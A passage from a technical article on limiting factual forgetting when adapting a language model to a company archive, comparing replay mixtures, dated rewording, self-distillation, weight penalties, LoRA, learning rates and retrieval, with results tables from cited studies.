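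That accuracy result makes general weakness a less likely cause if the figures come from comparable models, but it doesn't show that narrow data is the cause. Clinical text also contains new facts, and its treatment guidance may contradict older guidance in the original corpus. Any of these could make a model give wrong answers, and comparing finished models can't separate their effects.

*Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,260 questions and answers so that it could answer questions about Lamini, a software library whose function names the model had probably never seen. GPT-4 compared the model's replies to test questions with the reference answers and rated 43.88% as correct, 37.75% as correct with extra details, and 18.36% as wrong.

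Porwal and colleagues attribute the errors to the difficulty of learning new information through fine-tuning rather than to a difference in style, although the documentation combined an unfamiliar subject with unfamiliar names. There is no matching figure for the model before fine-tuning, so the 18.36% doesn't measure how many errors the fine-tuning caused.

The true error rate could be higher. The model's replies averaged 86 words, against 48 in the reference answers, and GPT-4 was given only the reference answer and the reply, so it had no documentation to check the extra details against. If an answer about Brennick correctly named Daly but included a made-up previous job for him, GPT-4 could easily rate it as correct with extra details.

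Someone who suspects mismatch in their own project can run the comparison that these accounts lack by asking the base model and the trained model the same questions. They can then check whether the errors concern facts that the new text repeated, added, contradicted or never mentioned. If errors rose only for contradicted facts, that would be evidence against style as the main cause.

### Testing mismatch by itself

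None of these studies changed the kind of text while keeping the facts the same. Mousavi and colleagues kept the mismatch with OLMo's corpus small throughout. The web pages in the other experiment combined new subjects, new events and repeated material, and nobody sorted the pages' claims into known, new and contradictory. The experiments with invented places and people changed the facts but kept the style fixed.

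The OLMo result shows that a close match with the original corpus doesn't prevent forgetting. OLMo was the only one of the three models with a published corpus, and its recall fell furthest. The models also differed in learning rate and earlier training, so this doesn't show that publishing a corpus makes forgetting worse. The researchers didn't use OLMo2-7B's public corpus to choose or mix the new text, so the corpus being public can't explain that model's large gains on news questions.

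A direct test could start with several thousand facts that a base model already recalls reliably. Researchers would write each fact in encyclopedia prose, in the clipped style of a safety notice, and in Armenian, then train a separate copy of the model on each version. They would use the same number of tokens and weight updates for each copy, then test the copies on other facts the base model had known. Further copies would train on the same three kinds of text with new or contradictory facts added.

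If the copies trained only on known facts forgot more as the text became less familiar, the mismatch with the original training data would itself be causing forgetting. If they stayed accurate until new or contradictory facts appeared, those facts would be the main cause. Researchers could run this experiment on an open-weight model without seeing its corpus, but a model such as OLMo, whose training data is public, would also let them measure how unusual each kind of text was.

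## Choosing the training data when the original corpus is unavailable

Until someone runs that experiment, a trainer has to prepare the Brennick archive without knowing how much harm an unfamiliar style does by itself. The trainer can still decide which claims stay in the data, how the text presents them, how often each appears, and what other text to mix in.

### What to remove

Dropping every unknown fact from the training data would avoid most of the forgetting that Kaplan and colleagues measured, but it would also remove the facts that a company wants the model to learn from its archive.

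A narrower filter that removes new facts nobody will ask about makes more sense. An archive holds many of these, such as invoice numbers, discontinued part codes and the names of people at a 2011 meeting. Learning them can still disturb the weights, and removing them loses little. Fine-tuning examples meant to teach a format or a tone don't need unknown facts, so the trainer can replace any that contain them with questions the model already answers correctly.

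Deleting what the model already knows to save tokens would be a mistake. Dang and colleagues found that when all the questions about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by about 54% of its baseline value in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 81% in Qwen3 8B and 74% in Qwen2.5 32B. The two larger models lost more even though their training schedule was gentler. If the archive names 200 unfamiliar plant managers, it should also keep, or gain, some passages about managers the model can already name.

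The trainer should sort contradictory claims by cause. Misprints and confirmed errors can be deleted. Documents that name Novak as chief executive should stay, because they were correct when Brennick published them, but repeated copies can skew the data. If fifty saved versions of a contact page name Novak and three articles name Daly, the outdated answer appears far more often than the current one. Keeping one copy of the page corrects much of this imbalance.

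### Adding dates and sources

A trainer can rewrite documents so that each claim includes its date. The sentence "Petra Novak, chief executive, opened the new test hall" could become "In March 2024 Petra Novak, then chief executive of Brennick, opened the new test hall, according to a company press release." The date belongs in the sentence because training software cuts long documents into blocks of a few thousand tokens, and a date on the title page of an annual report may end up in a different block from a name on page 20.

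Users rarely put dates in their questions. If every passage about Daly begins with "In May 2026", the model may link his name to that month and keep answering "Novak" when a question has no date. A trainer can date all the passages about Novak but write some of those about Daly in the present tense, without a date. A passage that connects the two ("Daly succeeded Novak in March 2026") shows when each answer is correct. This kind of rewriting also reduced priming in experiments by Sun and colleagues.

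There is some evidence that labelling text with its date helps. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on news with the year written before each text memorised facts from the training period better than models trained without the years. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) report in *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* that labelling text with its source, by putting the website's name before it, increased how much knowledge a model could store.

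None of this directly tests a model that learned an undated answer from an unavailable corpus and is then trained on a dated replacement. A trainer could test this on a few hundred changes of officeholder by training one copy of the model on dated passages and another on the same passages without dates, then asking both copies who held each office before the change and who holds it now.

### Varied wording instead of repetition

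A fact usually has to appear several times before a model learns it, but the wording can vary. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) compared identical and reworded repetitions by teaching Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one after another, including that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C.

In one condition, the model trained on a single statement of each fact, repeated many times in two formats. In the other, it trained on 24 different examples per fact, including rewordings, questions with answers, scenarios showing the fact's consequences, and contrasts between the fact and the common knowledge it contradicts. After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 46% of new questions about the first nineteen with varied examples and 1% with repeated statements. On a second set of facts,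 the figures were 36.8% and 2.9%.

In a further experiment, the team taught the model one original fact and then ten others, and varied the training text for the original fact and the later ones separately. How well the model remembered the original fact depended on the wording of the later facts. The table shows how many questions about the original fact it answered correctly after this training.

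| Training text for the ten later facts | Original fact taught by repetition | Original fact taught by varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 7.8% |
| Varied examples | 47.8% | 44.2% |

Teaching a fact carefully did not protect it from careless training afterwards. The model had not completely lost the facts it could no longer answer questions about. In 54 cases where it failed every question about a fact taught by repetition, a median of 69% of the original gain in the statement's log-probability remained. About 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later. For example, a user who asks about one Brennick plant might get the name of another plant's manager.

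Variety may not be the whole explanation, because the repeated statements also changed the weights more. But training on the repeated statement for 192 steps instead of 24 did not consistently improve accuracy on questions that required applying the fact.

Even with varied examples, the model's average score on 100 unrelated questions testing mathematics, academic subjects and format-following fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after it was taught twenty facts. Part of the drop may come from teaching the facts one after another, which someone with a whole archive can avoid by shuffling the documents.

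A language model can write the 24 versions of each claim, which would be impractical by hand. In synthetic continued pretraining, introduced by Yang and colleagues in 2024, a model picks out the people, products and places in a small set of documents and writes many new passages about how they are related. The trainer then continues pretraining on those passages. The writing model may add details of its own. A wrong start date for Daly, copied into 24 passages, would act as one consistent error, the kind that competed best with the truth in Krestnikov's experiments. The trainer should compare a sample of the passages with the original documents and check that the dates are still there.

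### How much old text to replay

Replay mixes old text into the new data so that training keeps reinforcing what the model learned before. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) gives the best-known recipe. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, then continued training it on either newer English web text or German web text. They kept the total token count fixed, so each replayed token displaced a new one.

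Before the second stage, the model's loss on the Pile (its average prediction error per token) was 2.17. The table gives the losses afterwards, and lower is better.

| Replay share | English stage: loss on the Pile | English stage: loss on new text | German stage: loss on the Pile | German stage: loss on new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
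| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | not tested | not tested | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |

Even 1% replay removed more than half of the increase in loss in the German stage and barely slowed the learning of German. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 5% replay for the small change in text and 25% for the large one. With those shares, the average of the old and new losses nearly or exactly matched that of a model trained from scratch on both datasets. Ibrahim and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek replayed 30% while training on 6 trillion tokens, and that another team replayed 60%.

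Replay requires more computation if the trainer wants to keep all the new data. With a replay share of r, each new token requires 1 ÷ (1 − r) tokens of training, so 25% replay takes 1.33 times as much computation as no replay, and 50% takes twice as much. Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, compared using this extra computation for replay with using it to train a larger model. They trained models of 99 million to 6 billion parameters on English, French and German in turn, with 100 billion tokens of each. Going from no replay to 25% was a better use of computation than enlarging the model, but going from 25% to 50% was not.

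These experiments measured losses and general benchmarks, and Abbes and colleagues acknowledge that they largely did not examine changes in factual knowledge. Zucchet and colleagues did track facts, and their replay data was the best possible because it described the same fictional people the model had already learned about. Even so, replay only reduced the final loss of old knowledge, and the paper is inconsistent about whether it also lessened the early collapse.

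Their results don't directly give a recommended share of old data. They set a weight for how often an old person appeared relative to a new one, and because the 64,000 old people outnumbered the 4,000 new ones by 16 to 1, even a weight of 0.1 would make about 62% of the biographies old. They also plotted the outcome as curves without giving percentages. The experiment does show that replaying the right facts can be insufficient, and a trainer without access to the original corpus has worse data to replay.

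Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing several shares in short runs, because differences in loss appear early. Factual forgetting can appear later, as it did in Dang's continued-pretraining tests, so a share that looks sufficient in a short run needs checking again during the full run.

### Letting forgetting set the share

A fixed share spends as much on text the model still predicts well as on text it is losing. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, let the two kinds of text compete for places in each training batch:

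1. Before the main run, they train a copy of the base model on the new data alone and record its loss on each block of new text. They also record the base model's loss on each block of replay text.
2. At each step, they draw twice as many blocks as the batch can hold, about half of them new and half old, and compute the current model's loss on all of them.
3. They subtract the recorded loss from the current one. For a new block, the difference estimates how much the model still has to learn. For an old block, it measures how much the model has forgotten.
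4. They train on the half with the highest scores.

At the start of training, the current model is the base model, so every block of old text scores zero and the batch contains only new text. Old text is added as the model starts to forget, and it made up 19–32% of the batch late in training. When the team adapted a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model to German, the kinds of web text most vulnerable to forgetting were replayed at up to 2.1 times their share of the replay pool, while mathematics textbooks were replayed at less than their share.

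On legal text, the method learned as much as a run with 10% fixed replay, while general loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125 and accuracy on multiple-choice tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. Both runs used the same number of training tokens, but replay on demand also needs the specialised copy and a scoring pass over twice the batch. A forward pass takes about a third as much compute as a full training step on the same text, so scoring alone adds roughly two-thirds to the compute used for training. A smaller model can do much of this work. A sequence of batches chosen by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model worked about as well as 32% fixed replay for a 35-billion-parameter one.

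For a single company archive, a fixed share of old text is simpler and may be good enough. Old text is still more useful later in the run, once the model has begun to forget.

### Three substitutes for the missing corpus

All these methods assume that the trainer has old text to replay. With a closed corpus, the trainer has to use something else.

| Substitute | What it can preserve | Main weakness |
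|---|---|---|
| Open web text | Prediction of general text, and facts that are common on the web | Contains facts the base model lacks or disputes |
| Text generated by the base model | The model's usual wording, formats and answers | Contains the model's own false statements, and little about rare subjects |
| Facts the model is known to hold | Those facts, and practice in recalling facts about a named subject | Covers only what the trainer thought to test |

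### Open web text

Thede and colleagues tried this substitute on Qwen3.5, whose corpus is unavailable, by replaying data from the Nemotron corpus. Without replay, adapting the 9-billion-parameter model to German raised its general loss by 0.419 and lowered its scores on the multiple-choice tests by 10.8 points. With 32% replay, the loss rose by 0.019 and the scores fell by 3.9 points. Replay therefore prevented 95% of the increase in loss and 64% of the drop in test scores.

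As a rough comparison, when a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model replayed Nemotron data, 32% replay prevented 70% of the damage to loss and 54% of the damage to test scores. So in these two cases, the borrowed text protected abilities at least as well as native text, but it prevented much more of the damage to loss than to abilities.

Thede and colleagues explain why. If training changes the weights by Δ, the average loss on the replay text changes by about

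g · Δ + ½ Δᵀ H Δ,

where g is the slope of that loss at the base model's weights and H describes its curvature. On its own corpus, a well-trained model is near the bottom of the curve, so g is close to zero and nearly any change raises the loss. Reducing the loss then means moving back towards the base model. On borrowed text, g is not zero, and the model can also reduce the loss by learning the borrowed text. A trainer who watches only the replay loss could mistake that learning for retention.

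Replaying borrowed text can also push the model back towards the answers the archive is meant to replace. C4 is old enough to contain many outdated claims, and a newer collection could hold dozens of undated pages naming Novak. The trainer can search the replay text for the names and posts that the archive changes, then remove the matching passages or add dates to them. Text published after the base model's knowledge cutoff is a poor choice because it adds new facts beyond those in the archive.

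Nvidia's Minitron team faced a related problem in 2024 when it compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B. It trained smaller models to imitate the output probabilities of these larger ones, the teachers, but had to use a different dataset because it had no access to the teachers' original data. The team found that lightly fine-tuning each teacher on the new dataset first improved the results. This is some evidence that mismatch matters by itself, because a teacher's probabilities are a poorer guide on text unlike its own corpus. But the dataset presumably held new facts too, and the team was trying to make small models perform well, not to measure false statements. Someone who wants to preserve the base model's knowledge should be cautious about copying this practice, because a teacher adapted to the Brennick archive has already begun to forget. The trainer should therefore keep an untouched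 copy for comparison.

### Text generated by the base model

Training on text sampled from the base model avoids the problem with the slope. The base model is already the best predictor of text sampled from it at a temperature of 1, so g is zero on average and training on this text should pull the weights back to where they started. This approach needs no outside data, and the text matches the model's style because the model generated it.

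That average applies to an unlimited supply of samples. A trainer who generates a few million tokens and repeats them trains the model on whatever those passages contain, including any plant managers it made up. Sampling at a low temperature, or keeping only the passages that read well, moves the text further from the model's distribution and reinforces any errors that remain.

In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that models learn from their own false statements. They trained six Qwen and OLMo models by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning, answers a question and receives a reward if the final answer is right. Some of the reasoning behind correct answers contained false statements, and the reward reinforced those too. The researchers turned these statements into multiple-choice questions and tested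 the models on them at intervals during training.

The models' rate of choosing a false statement rose by an average of 4.83 points after the training step that rewarded it. The rise was 0.17 points for false statements about questions the models never trained on. The models learned statements they had retracted later in the same reasoning just as well as the others. They also became less likely to abstain when asked about a statement the training had rewarded.

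The result comes from reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of selected outputs, so the effect of replaying generated text could be larger or smaller. Choosing a false statement from a list is also easier than producing it unprompted. But ordinary next-token training raises the probability of every sentence in the data, true or false, and 25–55% of the sentences in these models' reasoning contained a false claim. Generated replay is safer for tasks that need few facts, such as summarising a supplied document or following a format. The trainer would have to check the claims in encyclopedic passages before replaying them.

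### Facts the model is known to hold

The trainer has already found some reliable replay material while sorting the archive. When the base model answers a question correctly in nearly all of its samples, the answer is a fact that the model has already learned and that the trainer can confirm is true. Training on these facts neither teaches the model anything new nor reinforces its mistakes.

Dang and colleagues tested a version of this called KnownPatch, which puts the known facts at the end of training. They fine-tuned a model first on questions about unknown people only, the worst case in their earlier experiments, and then on questions about known people. The questions about known people made up 5%, 10% or 20% of all the training data. For comparison, they trained a second model on the same questions in shuffled order and a third only on questions about known people.

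With 20% known questions at the end, the model was nearly as accurate on other known people as the model trained only on known facts, and slightly more accurate on real questions from Wikidata. The shuffled model did worse on both. Even 5% at the end worked substantially better than the same 5% mixed in. The patch also helped when it left out one of the four attributes, which suggests that it does more than refresh particular facts. The team proposes that recent training on known people restores the model's attention to the name in the question.

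The results fit those of O'Neill and colleagues, who found that the most recent training largely determined which earlier facts the model could still use. KnownPatch may exploit this weakness by ending with harmless training data. The final stage might make the model worse at recalling the new facts, which are the reason for the training, but the comparison measured accuracy only on facts the model already had. The experiment also used short questions and answers, and nobody has tried the patch after continued pretraining on an archive.

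A set of known facts can't replace general text because it contains no long documents, code or unfamiliar styles. In the Kaplan experiment, training on well-known facts also failed to protect weakly held ones.

### One mixture in tokens

Suppose Brennick's archive contains 100 million tokens and the trainer wants to adapt an 8-billion-parameter base model. The amounts below are invented, but the shares come from the ranges tested in the experiments.

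| Step | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Archive as collected | 100 million |
| After removing copies, boilerplate and facts nobody will ask about | 60 million |
| With three reworded, dated versions of each remaining document | 240 million |
| Open web text, checked for disputed facts and mixed in throughout | 64 million |
| Known facts, saved for the end | 16 million |
| Total | 320 million |

The web text and the known facts together make up 80 million tokens, or 25% of the total. Ibrahim and colleagues chose the same share for new text that differed greatly from the original, and it was the highest share that Abbes and colleagues found worthwhile. The known facts alone make up 5%, the smallest patch that Dang and colleagues tested.

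Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so this run needs 6 × 8 billion × 320 million, or about 1.5 × 10¹⁹, operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 11 hours, compared with 8 hours without replay. With only 8 hours available, 25% replay would leave room for 180 million tokens of archive text instead of 240 million. Dropping one of the reworded versions of each document would reduce the archive text to that size without removing any facts.

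Preparing the data may take more work than the training. If each fact is written in ten passages of 100 tokens, 16 million tokens would require 16,000 known facts. If the model reliably knows half of the candidate facts, the trainer has to test 32,000 questions and, at 20 answers per question, check 640,000 answers. Writing 180 million tokens of new versions takes another large model many hours, and someone has to check a sample of them.

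The trainer can save some of that effort by starting with a smaller mixture. Three short runs with 5%, 10% and 25% replay, each tested on the same few thousand known facts, would show whether the larger share is worth the extra third in cost on this archive. The trainer should also compare web text and known facts separately, because nobody has tested how well they work together.

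## Limiting changes to the model, or using retrieval instead

Besides choosing the data, the trainer can limit what training changes in the model. The right limit depends on what the training is for. If Brennick only wants replies to customers in a set format, the model needs no new facts, and the trainer can block most of the learning that causes forgetting. If the model has to know what is in the archive, the trainer needs a method that adds new facts while preserving old ones. The trainer can also leave the facts out of the weights and use retrieval, in which a search system adds the relevant documents to the prompt when a user asks a question.

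### Teaching a format without new facts

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to answer questions in a new format without learning the new facts in its training data. They used the same mix of known and unknown questions as in their main forgetting experiment, but froze some of the weights of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model during training.

| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Known training questions answered | Held-out facts answered |
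|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers, output matrix only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward layers, input matrices only | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| All of the feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

The more unknown facts the model learned, the more held-out facts it generally lost, whichever weights were trained. Freezing weights therefore seems to protect old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. Removing the unknown facts from the data preserved even more old facts, so freezing is most useful when the trainer can't tell which examples contain unknown facts.

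The paper is inconsistent about larger models. Its appendix on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models states that training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, and that training a single attention matrix was the only approach that did. But it cites the small model's results, in which training all the attention weights worked at least as well. Someone with a larger model should try both approaches.

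### Teaching new facts with self-distillation

Self-distillation leaves all the weights free to change but penalises changes in the model's output probabilities. Kaplan and colleagues trained with the loss

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × L_distill(θ; θ₁).

The first term is the ordinary next-token error. The second compares the model in training, θ, with a frozen earlier copy of it, the teacher θ₁:

L_distill = τ² × average over tokens of KL(softmax(z₁ ÷ τ) ‖ softmax(z ÷ τ)).

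Here z₁ and z are the scores that the teacher and the model give to every possible next token, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The temperature τ works as it does in sampling, so a value below 1 gives the most probable tokens more weight. The factor λ sets the strength of the penalty.

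The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the base model for one pass on known questions only, so that it learns the format.
2. Freeze a copy of this model as the teacher.
3. Continue training on known and unknown questions together, with λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

The penalty uses only the new training examples, so the method doesn't need the original training data. It needs the teacher's predictions for every example, which increases computation by roughly a third.

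Accuracy on held-out facts fell about 15 points from its peak with ordinary training, but about 2 points, to 90.8%, with self-distillation. The self-distilled model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on held-out facts ended 5 points below that of the model trained only on known facts. In the two larger models, this gap was 2 to 3 points with self-distillation and 11 to 12 with ordinary training.

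The method also helped with facts the small model had stored less firmly. Accuracy on MaybeKnown questions ended at about 58% instead of 43%. The method made no difference on WeaklyKnown questions, where accuracy was only 13–14% with either method.

When the team used the untouched base model as the teacher, the student learned new facts much more slowly and its final held-out accuracy was lower than with any other teacher they tried, perhaps because the penalty also discouraged it from learning the format. Teachers copied after two or more passes preserved less than the one copied after the first. Penalties weaker than λ = 1 allowed more forgetting, and λ = 1.5 delayed learning.

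The penalty apparently only needs to preserve the balance between plausible answers, such as Italy and Greece. In the experiment with 10,000 invented places, the team applied it only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. Forgetting was about 3 points, close to the result with the full penalty. When the team applied it to 76 random tokens instead, forgetting was about 10 points, the same as with no penalty.

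### Penalties on the weights

A trainer could instead penalise changes in the weights. Kaplan and colleagues compared several such methods on the same questions, using the best setting they found for each. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero. A distance penalty pulls them towards an earlier copy of the model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same, but pulls harder on the weights that matter more for old data. Because the pretraining data wasn't available, the team estimated how much each weight mattered from the known questions.

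| Method | Held-out facts answered | Unknown facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| Distance penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

A much stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the unknown facts. According to the interference theory, this could be because a distance penalty is the same for two weight changes of equal size, even if they affect the model's answers very differently, whereas an output penalty depends on the effect on the answers.

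### Ordinary instruction data

The team also tried freezing and self-distillation on 15,000 Alpaca examples, without adjusting the settings. A larger Llama model compared the trained model's replies to 200 instructions with reference replies. The middle column shows how often it preferred the trained model's reply, counting ties as half.

| Training | Replies preferred | Held-out facts answered, change from the start |
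|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.8% | – |
| Ordinary training | 50.5% | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | +3.1 points |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | +4.3 points |

Both methods preserved more facts than ordinary training, but the test was small. Self-distillation preserved about 13 more of the 229 held-out facts. The base model's own score for replies varied between 37.8% and 39.8% across repeated measurements, so the 1.8-point lead over ordinary training could be noise. Training only the attention layers apparently made the replies somewhat worse, which is a drawback if the purpose of the training is to produce good replies.

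### A penalty that blocked learning

Mousavi and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they added an output penalty to their training on updated Wikipedia pages. One set of runs used the original model as the teacher, with λ = 10. Another used the model from the end of the previous pass, with λ = 1. Each cell gives factual recall, then the score on unrelated skills. The last three columns show results after ten passes.

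| Model | Before training | No penalty | Original model as teacher | Previous pass as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 41% / 64% | 35% / 56% | 43% / 62% | 42% / 56% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% / 72% | 51% / 44% | 53% / 69% | 54% / 50% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30% / 50% | 40% / 26% | 32% / 49% | 36% / 35% |

When the original model was the teacher, unrelated skills stayed within 3 points of their starting level. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that this penalty also suppresses learning. The evidence is clearest for the smallest model, whose recall rose by 2 points instead of 10. The 8-billion-parameter Llama learned little under any method, so the penalty can't be the only obstacle for that model. OLMo's recall ended higher with this penalty than without one, but it never approached the 49% it briefly reached with the previous pass as teacher.

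Runs with the penalties also took more computation, up to 83 hours on two processors, compared with up to 53 hours on one processor for the other runs.

### Why the two results differ

Nobody has tested the differences between the two experiments one at a time, so these explanations are conjecture. The teacher is one likely cause. Kaplan and colleagues used a model that had already learned the question format, and in their own test, learning also slowed when the teacher was an untouched base model. In the Wikipedia runs, changing the teacher after every pass allowed more learning but let the losses accumulate.

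The strength of the penalty could matter even more. Suppose the base model gives "Novak" a probability of 95% and "Daly" 1% when asked for Brennick's chief executive, and every new text names Daly. If τ is 1 and both parts of the loss cover the same tokens equally, the lowest possible loss is where

P(Daly) = (1 + λ × teacher's P(Daly)) ÷ (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, Daly gets 50.5% and Novak 47.5%, so the model's answer narrowly changes to Daly. With λ = 10, Daly gets 10% and Novak 86%, and the model would keep answering "Novak" however long the training lasted. Kaplan's settings, with τ = 0.5, would give Daly about 63%. If the latest model replaces the teacher after each pass, the old answer's probability falls each time. Real training adjusts shared weights across many texts, so it won't match these figures exactly.

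The same arithmetic suggests that an output penalty holds back contradictory facts more than new ones. If the teacher gives each possible name for the plant manager at most 5% probability, a new name can reach at least 9% with λ = 10, while every rival ends below 5%. Self-distillation's success with unknown facts therefore doesn't guarantee that it can replace Novak with Daly. A trainer could switch off the penalty for passages about disputed facts, but this is untested.

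The data and the trained weights also differed. Half of Kaplan's training examples were questions the model could already answer, so the penalty directly protected the same kind of facts as those in the test. The Wikipedia runs used long documents and trained only attention matrices, which may have limited learning even without a penalty.

A different kind of teacher might avoid the problem with contradictions. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts as self-distillation any method whose teacher is the same model, an earlier version of it, or the same model given different input. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) describes the last type. The frozen teacher sees a correct example in its prompt, while the student sees only the question x:

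L(θ) = KL(student's probabilities given x ‖ teacher's probabilities given x and the example).

The student generates its own answers during training and learns to make them more like the teacher's. A teacher given a text about Daly's appointment should answer "Daly", so the loss would no longer train the student to answer "Novak".

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) applies this approach to facts missing from the model's pretraining data, such as which regions the 2025 Myanmar earthquake affected. These facts don't contradict what the model had already learned. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) examines conflict between path-finding tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning caused more forgetting when a new task conflicted with earlier ones, whereas using a teacher with hints kept the changes close to the steps that needed correcting. It is unknown whether this also applies to facts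 about companies.

### Learning rate and length of training

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. Öncel and colleagues found that higher rates made models both gain and lose more answers. The best rate for factual questions differed between models, as these average macro-F1 scores on the news questions show:

| Model | Before training | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | About 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
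| Gemma-3-1B | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| OLMo2-1B | 0.45 | 0.50 | – | 0.44 | – |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.42 | – | – |

Öncel and colleagues recommend a learning rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁵ when factual recall is the aim. They base this on Gemma, the only model they tested in detail. OLMo2-1B scored slightly below its starting point at nearly the same rate, and Llama-3.2-1B lost 5 points at a third of that rate. It would be safer to start near 10⁻⁶ and try a few higher values on a sample of the archive.

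General benchmarks can't replace a factual test for choosing the rate. Gemma's average on 13 general benchmarks rose from 0.46 to 0.52 at the highest rate, where its score on the news questions had already collapsed. Three of the 13 benchmarks account for all of the net gain.

Long runs may also be unnecessary. In the two models the team followed during training, scores levelled off within the first third of the run, or roughly 2 billion tokens. In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 7B's recall peaked after two of ten passes. Neither figure gives a stopping point for training on a company archive, which is much smaller and narrower than a web crawl, but both are reasons to save copies of the model early in the run.

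### How much capacity to give LoRA

LoRA adds two small matrices to each large one, and its rank r sets their size. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, rank 128 means training 128 × (4,096 + 4,096), or about 1 million numbers, instead of 16.8 million.

Öncel and colleagues compared LoRA ranks on Llama-3.2-3B, adapting both attention and feed-forward layers. The macro-F1 score on later events was 0.484 before training and 0.540 after training all the weights. LoRA reached 0.525 at rank 128 and 0.534 at rank 256. The gaps among the three trained models are no larger than the variation the team saw between repeated runs. On earlier events, all four models scored between 0.530 and 0.537.

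LoRA saved memory but not time. Removing the added matrices restores the base model exactly, so a failed update is easy to undo, but this doesn't prevent forgetting while the matrices are in use. In Kaplan's test, a model trained with LoRA still lost about 10 points from its peak at rank 64.

### Retrieval compared with training

With retrieval, the weights stay the same, so adding a fact can't make the model forget others. Replacing a document is enough to update an answer. Mousavi and colleagues compared retrieval with the best checkpoint from any of their training methods. Each table cell gives recall first for people and places that appear often in the pretraining corpus, then for those that appear less often.

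| Model | Before training | Best checkpoint | Search of all 9,171 pages | Search of the 100 main pages | Correct page supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 49% / 33% | 56% / 42% | 56% / 47% | 62% / 57% | 64% / 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% / 44% | 63% / 47% | 63% / 55% | 66% / 65% | 67% / 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38% / 22% | 50% / 33% | 56% / 44% | 59% / 54% | 62% / 58% |

Searching all the pages matched the best checkpoint on frequent names for two models and beat it for the third. On less frequent names, it scored 5 to 11 points higher for all three. The comparison favoured training, because the team picked the checkpoints by their scores on the same questions. Training did better on one measure. OLMo's best checkpoint reached 60% recall on 33 people and places, while searching all the pages reached it on only 25.

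The last three columns differ because of the search. Better retrieval helped most with less frequent names, which is encouraging for a far rarer name like Brennick.

Training comes closer to matching retrieval's accuracy when the training text restates the documents in many ways. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that synthetic continued pretraining on a small collection of documents raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions about them from 39.49% to 56.22%, with no documents in the prompt. This gain was more than 80% of the gain from retrieval. Adding retrieval to the trained model worked better than adding it to the base model, so the two methods can be combined.

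Retrieval doesn't help if the system never searches. In some systems the model decides when to search, and *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) points out that this often fails when partial knowledge makes the model confident in a wrong answer. A model that has stored Novak's name may answer without checking it. Brennick's system should therefore search the archive for every question about the company.

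### When models prefer memory to the supplied text

Retrieval still leaves a conflict between the prompt, where a passage names Daly, and the weights, which still contain Novak. The search may also return a 2024 report that names Novak, so each passage needs its date, and the search should rank the newest documents first when a question doesn't specify a date.

Early question-answering models often ignored passages that contradicted what they had learned in training. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another of the same type, for example changing Germany to Taiwan in a passage about the United States declaring war in 1917. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage. Models still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time when trained on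 one dataset, and up to 75% when trained on another. Larger models did this more often. Training on altered passages almost eliminated the problem.

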